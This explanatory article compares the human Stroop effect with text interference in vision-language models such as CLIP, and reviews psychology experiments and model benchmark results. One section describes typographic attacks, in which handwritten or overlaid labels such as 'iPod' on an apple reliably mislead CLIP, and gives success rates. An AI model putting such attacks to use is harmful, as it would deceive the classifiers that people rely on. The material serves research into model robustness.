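# The Stroop effect as an analogy for text interference in vision-language models

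## What is the Stroop effect, and why was it compared with CLIP?

The Stroop effect is the difficulty people have in naming the ink colour of a printed word when the word itself names another colour. People are slower to say "blue", and make more mistakes, when they see the word RED in blue ink than when they see a plain blue patch. The effect is named after the psychologist John Ridley Stroop, who published it in 1935. In 2021, researchers at the AI company OpenAI noticed something like it in CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. A paper label stuck on an object could change the category that CLIP assigned to the object, and CLIP made many errors when the researchers tested it on colour words in conflicting inks. Other researchers have since run Stroop tests on CLIP and newer models.

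### Stroop's experiments

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people read words faster than they name colours. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) tested how much each activity interferes with the other by combining a word and a colour in each item. His test sheets had a hundred words, which were the names of five colours (red, blue, green, brown and purple), and no word was printed in the colour it named. RED, for example, appeared equally often in blue, green, brown and purple ink.

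In the first experiment, 70 college students read the words aloud. They took an average of 43.3 seconds to read a hundred words in conflicting ink and 41.0 seconds to read the same words in black. Stroop judged this difference of 2.3 seconds, or 5.6 percent, to be unreliable by a strict standard. The difference was 3.64 times its "probable error", an old unit worth about two thirds of a standard error. That is roughly two and a half standard errors, and a psychologist today would probably report a small effect where Stroop reported none. The usual summary is that ink colour does not affect reading. MacLeod gives this summary in *The Stroop Effect*, a 2015 encyclopedia entry, and adds that Stroop's results replicate very well. It would be safer to conclude from the 1935 figures that ink colour hardly affects reading.

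In the second experiment, a hundred students named the ink colours and tried to ignore the words. As a control, they named the colours of solid squares arranged in the same order. They took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of a hundred squares and 110.3 seconds for a hundred conflicting words, an increase of 47.0 seconds, or 74 percent.

Stroop's handling of errors matters for any comparison with a machine. He told his subjects to correct every error, so most errors added time instead of remaining as wrong answers. For each uncorrected error, he added twice the average time per word, which raised the mean time on the conflicting words only from 108.7 to 110.3 seconds. Fifty-nine percent of the students left errors uncorrected, averaging 2.6 each in 200 responses, so less than 1% of the whole group's answers were left wrong. The students nearly always gave the right colour in the end, and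 the interference showed up almost entirely in how long they took.

In Stroop's third experiment, on practice, thirty-two students spent eight days naming the ink colour of conflicting words. Their time for a half-sheet of fifty words fell by 16.8 seconds, about a third, though some interference remained. When they went back to reading the words, the conflicting ink now slowed them badly. They averaged 34.8 seconds per half-sheet on the first day and 22.0 on the next. Stroop attributed the whole asymmetry between words and colours to training, because people have learned only to read a printed word but may name, admire, reach for or avoid a colour.

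### Congruent, incongruent and neutral items

Later experimenters added kinds of item that Stroop did not use, and with them a vocabulary. An incongruent item is a colour word in a conflicting ink, such as RED in blue. In a congruent item word and ink agree, as with RED in red. A neutral item names no colour. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Task Sets Compete in the Stroop Task*, give the example of the word "top" in blue, and many experiments use a row of Xs. Two differences then follow:

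interference = time on incongruent items − time on neutral items

facilitation = time on neutral items − time on congruent items

Suppose someone takes 800 milliseconds to respond to incongruent items, 700 for neutral ones and 670 for congruent ones. Interference is then 100 milliseconds and facilitation is 30. In *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, Algom and Chajut (2019) define the Stroop effect as the sum of the two, which is the 130-millisecond difference between incongruent and congruent items. MacLeod uses the term for the slowdown on incongruent items relative to a control. Stroop used no congruent items, so his 47 seconds measure interference relative to coloured squares.

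Algom and Chajut point to experiments in which most or all of the difference came from facilitation, meaning that the congruent word helped and the conflicting word did little harm. The result also depends on the choice of neutral item. People name the ink of an unrelated word such as "house" more slowly than that of a string such as "xxxx". Parris and colleagues review experiments in which even congruent words took longer than a row of Xs, so facilitation measured against the Xs was negative.

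Researchers usually apply the same subtractions to models using accuracy instead of response time. Interference is then the accuracy a model loses on incongruent images compared with neutral ones. A study with only congruent and incongruent images can measure the sum of interference and facilitation but cannot separate them. If a model gets the colour of every neutral image right, it cannot do better on congruent ones, so accuracy cannot show facilitation even if the matching word shifts the model's scores toward the correct colour.

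### How a contrastive model classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a contrastive model that scores how well an image matches a text. Its two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn the image and the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. These vectors, called embeddings, have the same length, and CLIP compares them to produce the score. Training uses large batches of images paired with their captions. It adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

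Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures into categories that nobody specified beforehand. The user writes one short text per category, for instance "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat". The text encoder embeds each of them, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the image vector f(I) and each text vector g(T):

s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

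This number is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The text with the highest similarity is the model's answer. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a Stroop test using ten texts stating that the words in the image are "written in" red, blue, green and so on. They took the best match as the model's answer for the ink color.

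Similarities become probabilities through a function called the softmax. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, write the rule out for CLIP. Each similarity is first multiplied by 100, and the probability of label c is

p(c) = exp(100 · s(c)) / [sum of exp(100 · s(k)) over all labels k]

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. In a made-up example, an image shows the word RED in blue ink, and the only candidate labels are one for blue ink and one for red. The ink alone would give a similarity of 0.25 with the blue label and 0.24 with the red one. Multiplied by 100, blue's lead of 0.01 becomes 1, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model gives the correct colour a probability of 73 percent. If the written word pulls the image vector slightly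 towards "red", raising the similarity with the red label to 0.28 while the other stays the same, red leads by 0.03. The scaled lead is then 3, so the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the wrong colour has a probability of 95 percent. More candidate labels would lower both probabilities but would not change the odds between these two.

A shift of 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, is therefore enough to replace a low-confidence right answer with a high-confidence wrong one. This makes a high probability for the written word poor evidence that the word outweighs everything else in the image vector. The probabilities also call for caution because, when Levine and colleagues tested CLIP models on ordinary image collections, the models' confidence did not match how often they were right. For two of the models, the best correction was to divide the scaled similarities by about 1.35 and 1.55. In the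 example, this would reduce odds of 20 to 1 to roughly 9 to 1 or 7 to 1, but the labels would stay in the same order, with red first.

Two features of this procedure affect the comparison with people. First, the image encoder produces a single vector for the entire picture, and the scoring step does not treat what the picture shows separately from the words written in it. Second, CLIP receives no instruction to name the ink color, and only the wording of the candidate texts defines the task.

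SigLIP-2, another contrastive model that Teker and colleagues tested, uses a sigmoid function instead of a softmax in training. The sigmoid scores each image-text pair independently, so the probabilities for the candidate texts need not sum to one. The answer is still the text with the highest score.

A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA or Qwen2-VL, takes an image and a written question and generates a text answer. The question can therefore specify whether to report the ink color or the written word, and the answer can include either, both or neither.

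### How the comparison began

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units, or "neurons", inside CLIP's image encoder. The study was not designed as a Stroop test, but it found that many units responded to one concept in very different forms. One unit became active for pictures of spiders, for Spider-Man and for an image of the written word "spider". CLIP had evidently learned to read, at least to some extent, during training. The paper credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing this and with proposing to attack the model with text.

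The researchers put wrong labels on several common objects and tested how CLIP classified them. In the example that reached the press, they taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple. CLIP classified it as an iPod, and according to Gizmodo, it did so with more confidence than it had shown for the bare apple. When OpenAI announced the work, it called such tricks typographic attacks and said they require only pen and paper.

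Goh and colleagues measured how often the trick works by having a program write words over photographs, always at the same eight places. Without text, CLIP's top category for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua," with a probability of 17.5 percent, just ahead of several other small dogs. With the word "pizza" written across the picture, "pizza" rose to 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 percent. If these probabilities came from the scoring rule described above, the odds of about 56 to 1 for "pizza" over "Chihuahua" correspond to a similarity lead of only 0.04.

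Across a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the success of the attacks depended heavily on the text. The word "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4 percent of the pictures as waste containers. "Shark" made it classify 62.2 percent as great white sharks, "meow" 46.5 percent as Siamese cats, and a row of dollar signs 36.4 percent as piggy banks. The writing altered only 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. Before the attacks, CLIP had classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly, so it could recognise most of what it then got wrong.

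Goh and colleagues wrote, "The model's response to these adversarial images is reminiscent of the Stroop effect". In their comparison, added text leads the model into errors, just as incongruent labels make people slower and more prone to error. A mislabelled apple is closer to picture-word interference, a related task in which people name a drawing with a conflicting word printed on it. But Goh and colleagues also tried the original Stroop task. They gave CLIP colour words in coloured ink and had it classify them by colour, with written labels as the candidates. They noted a difference from people: "Unlike humans, CLIP can't slow down to compensate for the harder task." Instead, they reported, it has "a very high error rate" on incongruent items.

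"Reminiscent" describes only a likeness in the results, and the paper immediately qualifies even that. But the paper's larger theme invited a stronger reading, because it compared units in CLIP with cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person, whether in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. OpenAI's announcement went further and suggested that abstraction might be "a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems". A reader can easily conclude from that suggestion and the Stroop passage that CLIP misnames the ink for the same reason that people hesitate over it, but the Stroop demonstration does not establish this.

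### Shared errors and shared mechanisms

Some later work no longer describes CLIP's behavior as merely "reminiscent" of the Stroop effect. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), which gave CLIP a larger Stroop test, concludes that the model "presents a strong Stroop effect" and is unable to avoid reading. The second claim implies a theory of why the effect occurs. As MacLeod explains, one long-standing account of the human effect holds that reading is automatic, so people cannot turn it off when told to ignore the word. To apply this account to CLIP, one would need to know what an instruction, or turning reading off, would mean in a model that compares vectors.

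People and CLIP can give the same wrong answer through quite different processes. A person who says "red" to blue ink may do so because the strongly practised route from print to speech produced a response before the weaker route from colour to speech could finish. On this account, the two responses compete, which takes time, and the speaker can sometimes catch and correct the mistake, as Stroop's subjects did. CLIP computes one vector for the image and picks the nearest text, so it can give the wrong colour merely because the written word moved that vector by a few hundredths. Teker and colleagues looked for the source of CLIP's errors in its embeddings and found that they encode the word's identity along stronger and more separable directions than the ink colour. This explains the model's behaviour and somewhat resembles the idea that words have the stronger pathway in people. However,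 it describes an arrangement of vectors, with no process unfolding over time and no second response to suppress.

Algom and Chajut observe that, after most of a century, there is still no agreed theory of the Stroop effect in humans. They attribute the effect to how strongly the word and the colour each attract attention. They disagree with what they call a growing consensus that it reflects conflict and cognitive control, the ability to favour what the task requires over a stronger habit. MacLeod lists three further models that each reproduce many of the main findings. Anyone who claims that CLIP shares the mechanism of the Stroop effect would first have to say which of these mechanisms they mean.

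Human and model behaviour can be compared directly, one feature at a time. Human interference runs mostly in one direction, varies with the word's meaning, persists when people try to ignore the word, and changes with the task, the timing and the preceding items. Each is a separate finding with its own experiments, and a model could reproduce the first without any of the others.

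## How strong is the interference in contrastive models, and does it run only one way?

The conflict mostly slowed Stroop's students down, but it leads CLIP to pick the wrong colour, usually the one the word names. The largest measurement is in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, for which Guillem Arias, Ramon Baldrich and Maria Vanrell tested CLIP on 495,000 synthetic images. They combined eleven colour names with ten ink colours and nine background colours, so that word, ink and background all differed within an image. They made 500 versions of each combination by varying the font, size and position of the word. CLIP chose among texts of the form "The word is written in red font", with one text per colour.

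On white backgrounds, CLIP picked the ink colour for 16.7 percent of the images, the colour named by the word for 81.1 percent, and a colour that matched neither for 2.2 percent. On coloured backgrounds, it picked the ink colour for only 2.35 percent, the named colour for 59.5 percent, and the background colour for 38 percent.

The background colour therefore replaced some answers that would otherwise have matched the word, as well as some that would have matched the ink. This complicates the usual summary that text overrides colour in CLIP, because colour confined to a few letters rarely outweighs the word they spell, but colour that fills the background often does.

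Before settling on these candidate texts, Arias and colleagues tried five wordings on images in which the written word, the ink and the background each indicated a different colour. With none of them did CLIP pick the ink colour for more than 2.4 percent of the images. CLIP picked the background colour for 38.6 percent of the images when the texts described the background, and for 38.0 percent when they described the ink. When the texts had the form "The text says red", CLIP picked the written word for 85.2 percent, the background colour for 14 percent and the ink colour for 0.8 percent. This last result bears on the direction of the interference, because the background colour sometimes led CLIP to the wrong answer even when the candidate texts were about the word.

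### Black, white and grey

CLIP also has a weakness with colours that is unrelated to reading. Arias and colleagues found it using 440,000 images that contained no text, only a simple shape such as a triangle or a circle on a plain background. The candidate texts named the colour of the object. When both shape and background were coloured (not black, white or grey), CLIP gave the shape's colour correctly for 83.4 percent of the images. When a black, white or grey shape was on a coloured background, it was correct for 0.15 percent and gave the background colour for 99.8 percent.

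The same thing happened in reverse when the texts named the colour of the background. With a chromatic shape on a black, white or grey background, CLIP was right for only 5.5 percent of the images and nearly always gave the colour of the shape. CLIP can use the labels "black", "white" and "grey", since it named the shape's colour correctly for 73.7 percent of the images in which both colours were achromatic. But it tends to choose a chromatic colour if one is present, whichever part of the picture the text mentions.

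Because CLIP is reluctant to name achromatic colours, a white background competes only weakly, and the test on white is close to a contest between word and ink alone. Grey and black inks are also at a disadvantage before the word has any influence. On white backgrounds, each ink colour appears in a tenth of the images, so one can convert the published breakdown into a success rate for each ink. CLIP named green, purple and blue ink correctly about a quarter of the time, and black, grey and brown ink about a tenth of the time. Brown counts as chromatic under this definition, so the reluctance to name achromatic colours cannot explain all the differences between inks.

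The interference also varies by word. On white backgrounds, CLIP followed the word PURPLE in about 88 percent of the images that contained it but GREY in only about 52 percent. In the set with coloured backgrounds, it followed WHITE in about a fifth of the images with that word. CLIP can presumably read WHITE about as well as PURPLE, so it can read a word without following it, because it is more likely to choose some labels than others.

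Differences between backgrounds are larger still. If each colour served equally often as the background, as the design implies, CLIP named the background colour in roughly 85 percent of images with a yellow or purple background. The figure was between 33 and 39 percent for red, green, blue, brown and pink, about 1 percent for black and close to zero for white. On yellow and purple backgrounds, CLIP therefore named the background colour far more often than the written word. This was the wrong colour for the task, but the result shows that the word's advantage depends on what else is in the image.

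### Word accuracy and ink accuracy

Teker and colleagues measured the two directions separately on the same images. They printed ten colour words in each of ten inks on a white background, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. Word accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model chose the correct text from ten candidates of the form "The text says RED". Ink accuracy is the same measure with ten candidates that named the ink. The two percentages need not add up to 100, because a model can get both the word and the ink right for the same image.

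On the incongruent images, CLIP identified the word correctly in 97.8 percent of cases (88 of 90) and the ink colour in 20.0 percent (18 of 90). SigLIP-2 scored 100 percent on the word and 5.6 percent on the ink. Random guessing among ten labels would give 10 percent, so SigLIP-2 did worse than chance on the ink. This would be expected if the model consistently follows something other than the ink, and it rules out the idea that SigLIP-2 merely lacks information about colour and guesses.

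With only 90 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for CLIP's ink accuracy is wide, from about 13 to 29 percent. Teker and colleagues therefore also generated 23,338 images, all but ten of them incongruent, with varied background textures, tones, saturation and brightness and slight spatial disturbances. CLIP's word accuracy was 99.5 percent and its ink accuracy 15.9 percent. The ink accuracy is close to the 16.7 percent that Arias and colleagues obtained on white backgrounds, even though the two groups used different image encoders. Arias and colleagues describe theirs as similar to a ResNet, an older design that processes an image through layers of small filters, while Teker and colleagues used a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one network or one set of images.

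In these tests the interference runs almost entirely from word to ink. CLIP got the ink wrong on 72 of the 90 incongruent images and the word wrong on two. SigLIP-2 got the ink wrong on 85 and never misread the word. Stroop's results were similarly lopsided, with 47 extra seconds for naming the inks and 2.3 for reading the words.

The resemblance is less exact than it looks, because accuracy close to 100 percent can conceal a small effect. Conflicting ink might narrow the correct text's lead over its rivals without changing the model's answer. Stroop could detect the 2.3-second difference only because he measured time. A comparable test for CLIP would have to measure how far the similarity scores move. In the larger study, 14 percent of answers matched the background colour, which shows that colour can change CLIP's response to a question about the text if there is enough colour in the image.

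### Why congruent images are not a baseline

Both models scored 100 percent on the ten congruent images with either set of texts. This does not prove that they can name colours or that the conflict alone causes their errors. A program that read the word and ignored the ink would also answer "red" for RED in red ink, and it would get every congruent image right and every incongruent one wrong. Algom and Chajut make the same point about people. They may answer a congruent item correctly because they read the word, and the experimenter cannot tell.

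Two hypothetical models both read very well and name the ink colour correctly on 100 percent of congruent images and 20 percent of incongruent ones. On neutral images, the first scores 95 percent and the second 30 percent. The conflicting word therefore lowers the first model's score by 75 points, but the second's by only 10. The second model is poor at naming colours to begin with, and 70 points of its perfect congruent score come from facilitation. Without the neutral images, both models would show an 80-point Stroop effect and seem to have the same defect.

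Many studies of people have this weakness too. In *Can the Stroop effect serve as the gold standard of conflict monitoring*, Algom, Fitousi and Chajut (2021) argue that most Stroop studies of cognitive control leave out neutral items, so some of what they report as interference may be facilitation.

The published experiments on CLIP offer only rough substitutes for a neutral condition. CLIP scored 83.4 percent on chromatic shapes without text, but a solid triangle shows much more colour than the strokes of a letter. Nonsense words are a closer substitute, and Teker and colleagues report that CLIP named the ink colour of these about 78 percent of the time. Measured against the nonsense words, CLIP's Stroop effect of 80 points would consist of about 58 points of interference and 22 of facilitation. This split is approximate because some of the nonsense words look like real colour names. Even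 so, it suggests that CLIP, like the first imaginary model, can usually name the colour of letters unless they spell a conflicting colour word.

### When colour is easier to tell apart than the word

In humans, interference usually runs from word to colour, but it can also run the other way. The 2023 review *The Stroop legacy* gives the automaticity of reading as the most common explanation for the usual direction. *A Reverse Stroop Task with Mouse Tracking* notes that researchers have studied the opposite direction much less.

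Algom and his co-workers give a different explanation, based on relative discriminability, their term for how easily people can tell an experiment's words apart compared with its inks. Experimenters measure it with two tasks that involve no conflict. In one, people name the inks of neutral words such as TABLE and STREET, and in the other they read colour words printed in black. Algom and colleagues state that whichever is easier to tell apart, the words or the inks, interferes more with the other.

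In an ordinary Stroop experiment the words are easier to identify than the colours, so they interfere with naming the ink. If the experimenter makes the two equally easy by adjusting the size and shape of the letters or the intensity of the colours, the effect disappears. If the experimenter makes the colours easier, the effect reverses and the ink disrupts reading. Algom and Chajut stress that these adjustments are slight. The words stay perfectly legible, the colours stay easy to identify, and the number of conflicting items doesn't change.

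An earlier study of numerals complicates the rule. Algom, Dekel and Pansky (1996) had people classify numerals by value or by physical size, which can conflict, as with a large 2 beside a small 8. They varied the stimuli to make value slightly easier, much easier, or harder to classify than size. When one was clearly easier, interference was asymmetric, as the rule predicts. When the two were about equally easy to classify, the asymmetry disappeared more reliably than the interference, which still appeared if value and size were correlated.

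The broadest evidence for the rule comes from Robert Melara and Algom, who analysed 35 published Stroop results and found a correlation of 0.78 between the size of the effect and the advantage of words over colours in the baseline tasks. Differences in discriminability could therefore account for about 61 percent (0.78 squared) of the variation between the results. Algom and colleagues report a second correlation, of 0.69, between the size of the effect and how well the word predicted the ink across an experiment. Such predictability is common. With four words and four inks, an experimenter who wants equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials has to show each matching pair three times as often as each conflicting pair. RED then appears in red ink half the time instead of a quarter of the time, so people gain something by attending to the word.

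The second correlation would account for about 48 percent of the variation. If both correlations come from the same 35 results, as they appear to, the factors must overlap, because the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. Studies with easy words must also have tended to use words that predicted the ink, so we cannot credit discriminability alone with the full 61 percent. The baseline tasks are also ambiguous. Practice makes people faster at reading black words, so the automaticity account also predicts a large baseline advantage for words. The experiments that alter fonts and colours are better evidence, because changing the font does not change how much practice someone has had at reading.

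The model tests avoid at least one complication, predictability. CLIP scores each image separately and learns nothing from one test image to the next. In the set of 100 images, every word also appeared once in every ink, so the word gave no clue to the colour.

### Making the word harder to read

One could test the rule on a model by changing the image until colour was easier to discriminate than text and seeing whether the interference reversed. Teker and colleagues did roughly half of this by altering the size, weight and contrast of the letters. In their tables for font size and weight, the shares of answers that matched the word and the ink add up to 110 percent, evidently because the ten congruent images count as matching both. Removing those ten from each column gives the following percentages for the 90 incongruent images. The contrast figures needed no correction.

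| Letters in the image | CLIP followed the word | CLIP followed the ink |
|---|---|---|
| 48 points | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 72 points | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 90 points, high contrast | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| 108 points | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Narrow font | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Medium contrast | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Low contrast | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| No contrast (letters invisible) | 0% | 100% |

The corrected figures for 90 points are identical to the ones Teker and colleagues list for high contrast, which supports the correction. But ink accuracy here is 12.2 percent, while the main test, which also used 90-point letters, gave 20.0 percent. The difference probably comes from the scoring. In the main test, the ten ink texts competed only with one another, but Teker and colleagues mention in an appendix note a "winner-takes-all" rule, under which texts about the word and texts about the ink compete directly. CLIP's ink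 accuracy on the basic images is therefore between 12 and 20 percent depending on the rule, and comparisons between studies should allow for that.

The paper's prose differs from its tables in other places. It gives CLIP's ink accuracy for legible words as 20 to 30 percent, while the uncorrected table ranges from 13 to 33 percent across sizes and weights. It also describes a stronger preference for the word in heavier type, but in the table CLIP followed the ink in 12 or 13 percent of incongruent images whether the type was light, normal or bold. According to the prose, the gap narrows only once the word becomes unreadable, but the contrast figures show it narrowing earlier. At low contrast, CLIP followed the ink nearly three times as often as at high contrast, though it still followed the word two times out of three.

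Surprisingly, larger words had less influence. Teker and colleagues attribute this at 108 points to letters running past the edge of the image, which makes the word harder to read. The images were only 256 pixels wide, so longer words may have run past the edge at smaller sizes too. This would also explain why a narrow font at 90 points gave the same result as a normal font at 48. Alternatively, larger words may have less influence because their letters show more colour, as a coloured background does. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but one could do so by enlarging the canvas along with the letters, or by thickening the strokes without changing the length of the word.

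CLIP never followed the ink colour more often than the word in any of these conditions while the word was still visible. In people, small changes to words that remain easy to read can reverse the interference. CLIP still followed the word most of the time at low contrast, and it followed the ink every time only when the letters had vanished into the background, which left an area of plain colour and no conflict.

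This difference does not yet refute the discriminability rule for models. Teker and colleagues weakened the word but did not make the colours easier to tell apart, and their ten inks included black and grey, which CLIP tends not to name, as well as similar colours such as red and pink. Nobody first measured how well the model separates the words alone and the inks alone and then matched the two. Teker and colleagues' analysis suggests that words start with a large advantage in CLIP's embeddings. If so, the rule would predict strong interference from the word in all of these conditions, which is compatible with the results so far. A proper test might use four very different colours, thick letters and words that look alike.

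SigLIP-2's results are harder to interpret. Letter size and weight made almost no difference, and its ink accuracy on incongruent images stayed between about 5 and 8 percent. Teker and colleagues conclude that changing the contrast did not weaken its preference for the word, but in their table colour won 66.7 percent of the comparisons at low contrast and the word won only 22.2 percent. Yet when the letters were invisible, colour won 11.1 percent, the word won 33.3 percent, and the rest were ties. SigLIP-2 cannot have read an invisible word, so something else must have decided those cases, perhaps a general preference for one form of candidate text. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from as few as nine comparisons. The results therefore don't establish a reversal or support the claim that the bias is rigid.

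### Signs and icons

Teker and colleagues also looked for conflicts in more realistic pictures made with the image generator FLUX.1. They gave CLIP two texts for each picture, one describing the writing and the other the main visual cue, which was usually a colour. CLIP favoured the colour in five of the ten examples they list: a green sign reading STOP, a green battery icon labelled as low, OFF in green neon, GO on a red traffic light and CONNECTED beside a red, crossed-out wifi symbol. It favoured the writing for DO NOT ENTER on a green sign and on a red one, EXIT on a red sign, a blue speed limit of 120 and the word LEFT next to an arrow pointing right.

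These results fit the coloured backgrounds better than the coloured letters. In most of the five pictures where CLIP scored the colour higher, the colour belongs to a sign, a lamp or an icon and covers far more of the image than the strokes of a letter. Teker and colleagues attribute the pattern to saliency, saying that text-heavy signs favour the word while icons or strong colours favour the colour. But they did not measure saliency separately, so their explanation rests on the outcomes it is meant to explain. The two DO NOT ENTER signs show the difficulty, since CLIP scored the writing higher on both, at 94.7 percent on green and 99.5 percent on red.

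The examples are also only loosely related to the Stroop task. A text stating that a sign reads STOP and another stating that it is green can both be true, so it is not an error for CLIP to score either one higher. In a Stroop test, the two candidate answers to "what colour is the ink?" exclude each other. Several of the signs also involve no colour conflict. Red is a normal colour for DO NOT ENTER, and the LEFT example is about the direction of an arrow. The ten pictures do show that CLIP's image vector is not always closest to a description of the writing.

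### Asking about the text and about the picture

Generative models can be tested in both directions with ordinary questions. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them on a range of conflict tasks. In one group of tasks, they put the name of one object over a photograph of another, such as "skateboard" over a tennis racket. They asked what either the text or the object was, and compared accuracy on the two questions for the same images.

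Thirty-five of the 47 models did better on the text than on the object by more than five percentage points. Average accuracy was 82.0 percent for questions about the text and 72.1 percent for questions about the object. For coloured words, 37 of the 43 models compared scored within five points on the two questions, and only four did clearly better on the word. (Wang and colleagues do not explain why four models are missing from this comparison.) The average still favoured the word by 8.4 points. The 37 models can have contributed little to that gap, so most of it must come from the four that clearly favoured the word, whose accuracy was probably at least 40 points higher on the word than on the colour. Strong interference from text seems to persist in a few of these models and to be slight or absent in most.

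A preference of this kind does not establish that interference is asymmetric, since a model may do better on text even without any conflict, merely because reading a clear caption is easier than recognising an object in a cluttered photograph. Measuring the asymmetry requires comparing how much each score drops when the other cue disagrees. A table in the appendix gives the scores for congruent and incongruent images. The models' average accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on congruent images to 93.1 percent on incongruent ones when they had to name the ink, and from 95.3 to 93.8 percent when they had to report the word. Neither drop is statistically significant, although in the main text Wang and colleagues report a robust effect across all tasks. For words laid over photographs of objects, accuracy fell further, from 97.7 to 81.3 percent.

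These models chose between two options, where guessing gives 50 percent, so their 93.1 percent is not directly comparable to CLIP's 20 percent with ten labels. Still, the gap is far too large for the number of options to explain. Most of the generative models that Wang and colleagues tested show little interference in either direction on plain colour words, and a conflicting label interferes much more with their recognising objects than with their naming colours.

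## Why does the word win over the colour?

Words interfere with naming colours more than colours interfere with reading words. Psychologists have explained this mainly by speed and practice. People process words faster than colours, and they have spent far more time reading words than naming colours. Speed has no obvious counterpart in CLIP, because its image encoder outputs a single vector for the word and colour together. Practice may have a counterpart, because CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and many web captions repeat words printed in the picture.

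### Does the faster process win?

On the speed account, the word and the colour both have to pass through a stage that can prepare only one response at a time. The word reaches it first, so the speaker has to deal with the word before naming the colour. When the task is reading, the colour arrives too late to interfere. In their 2000 review, *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, MacLeod and MacDonald call this the "horse race" account and describe it as the common view until the late 1970s.

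Glaser and Glaser's (1982) results count against the race account, in which the word interferes with the colour because it is processed first. They used a colour patch and a separate colour word, so that either could appear first. Showing the colour 400 milliseconds before the word did not slow reading at all. That lead should have been enough for the colour to interfere, since *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) puts the usual time for reading a colour word at 350 to 450 milliseconds and for naming a colour at 550 to 650. The word also caused very little interference when it appeared more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, although it should have won the race easily.

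Cohen and colleagues also mention data from Neumann in which showing the colour early slowed reading slightly under some conditions. A head start may therefore have some effect, but not nearly enough to reverse the usual pattern.

Dunbar and MacLeod (1984) slowed reading by printing the words upside down and backwards. People then took considerably longer to read the words than to name their colours, but the words interfered with colour naming as much as before. When reading became hard enough, the colours interfered with it too. Speed or difficulty evidently matters somewhat, but a race with a single winner cannot explain interference in both directions.

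Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016), in *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, compared people who process words at different speeds. They recorded the brain activity of 23 students who looked at plain words and coloured rectangles with no task. They timed the peak of the P3, a brain wave they took as a sign that the brain had identified the stimulus. The students then did a Stroop test. In those with weak interference, the wave peaked at 252 milliseconds for words and 260 for colours. In those with strong interference, it peaked at 271 for words and 256 for colours.

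The race account predicts the most interference in people whose brains identify words first, but Naber and colleagues found the reverse. They suggest that slower readers may have to give words more attention. The study was small, the average interference was only 15 milliseconds, and a correlation between individuals does not establish a cause. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple race.

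### Training people to name shapes

The practice account is as old as the observation that people read words faster than they name colours. In 1886 James McKeen Cattell wrote that people had connected words with their names so often that the process had become automatic. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) describes mixed results from early tests of this account. Brown reasoned in 1915 that extra practice should help colour naming more than reading, since people have had less practice at naming colours, but the ratio between colour-naming and reading times stayed about the same. Lund reported in 1927 that children below reading age named colours faster than they read words, which fits the practice account.

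Adults already have years of reading practice, so MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) trained people in a new skill from the beginning. They taught them to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names, using white shapes during training. They could then show a shape called "blue" in green and ask for either the shape's name or the ink colour. Cohen and colleagues give the results after 1, 5 and 20 days.

| Days of training | Trials per shape | Effect of ink on naming the shape | Effect of shape on naming the ink |
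|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | Interference and facilitation | None |
| 5 | 504 | Interference and facilitation | Interference only |
| 20 | 2,520 | Much smaller interference and facilitation | Large interference, slight facilitation |

After one day of practice, people took over 100 milliseconds longer to name the shapes than the inks. After twenty days, they named the shapes slightly faster. MacLeod and MacDonald say that by then the inks no longer interfered with naming the shapes, while Cohen and colleagues say that a little interference remained. On either account, the shapes now caused more interference than the inks did.

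People had practised shape naming for those twenty days, while their skill at colour naming can hardly have changed. Yet colour naming interfered with shape naming at first, and by the end the interference had reversed. Colour naming therefore looks automatic compared with a newly learned skill, but effortful compared with reading. MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree and that interference depends on how practised people are at one task relative to the other.

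The shape-naming experiment alone does not rule out the race account, because practice also made shape naming faster. The case for practice over speed also depends on the experiments in which the colour appeared early or the word was upside down. Those changed the order or speed of processing but did not produce the reversal that the race account predicts.

The effect of such training can last. *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (Grégoire and Poulin-Charronnat, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which shapes still interfered with colour naming three months after extensive training. Stroop found that eight days of colour naming interfered with reading, but this interference had mostly gone by the next test. People do not lose eight days of practice that quickly, so his subjects had probably kept attending to the ink out of habit and soon stopped.

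### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to test whether a difference in practice alone could produce the Stroop effect. In its basic version, one pair of input units represents red and green ink, and another represents the words RED and GREEN. Each pair connects to its own intermediate units, forming a colour pathway and a word pathway. Both pathways lead to the same two output units, for the responses "red" and "green".

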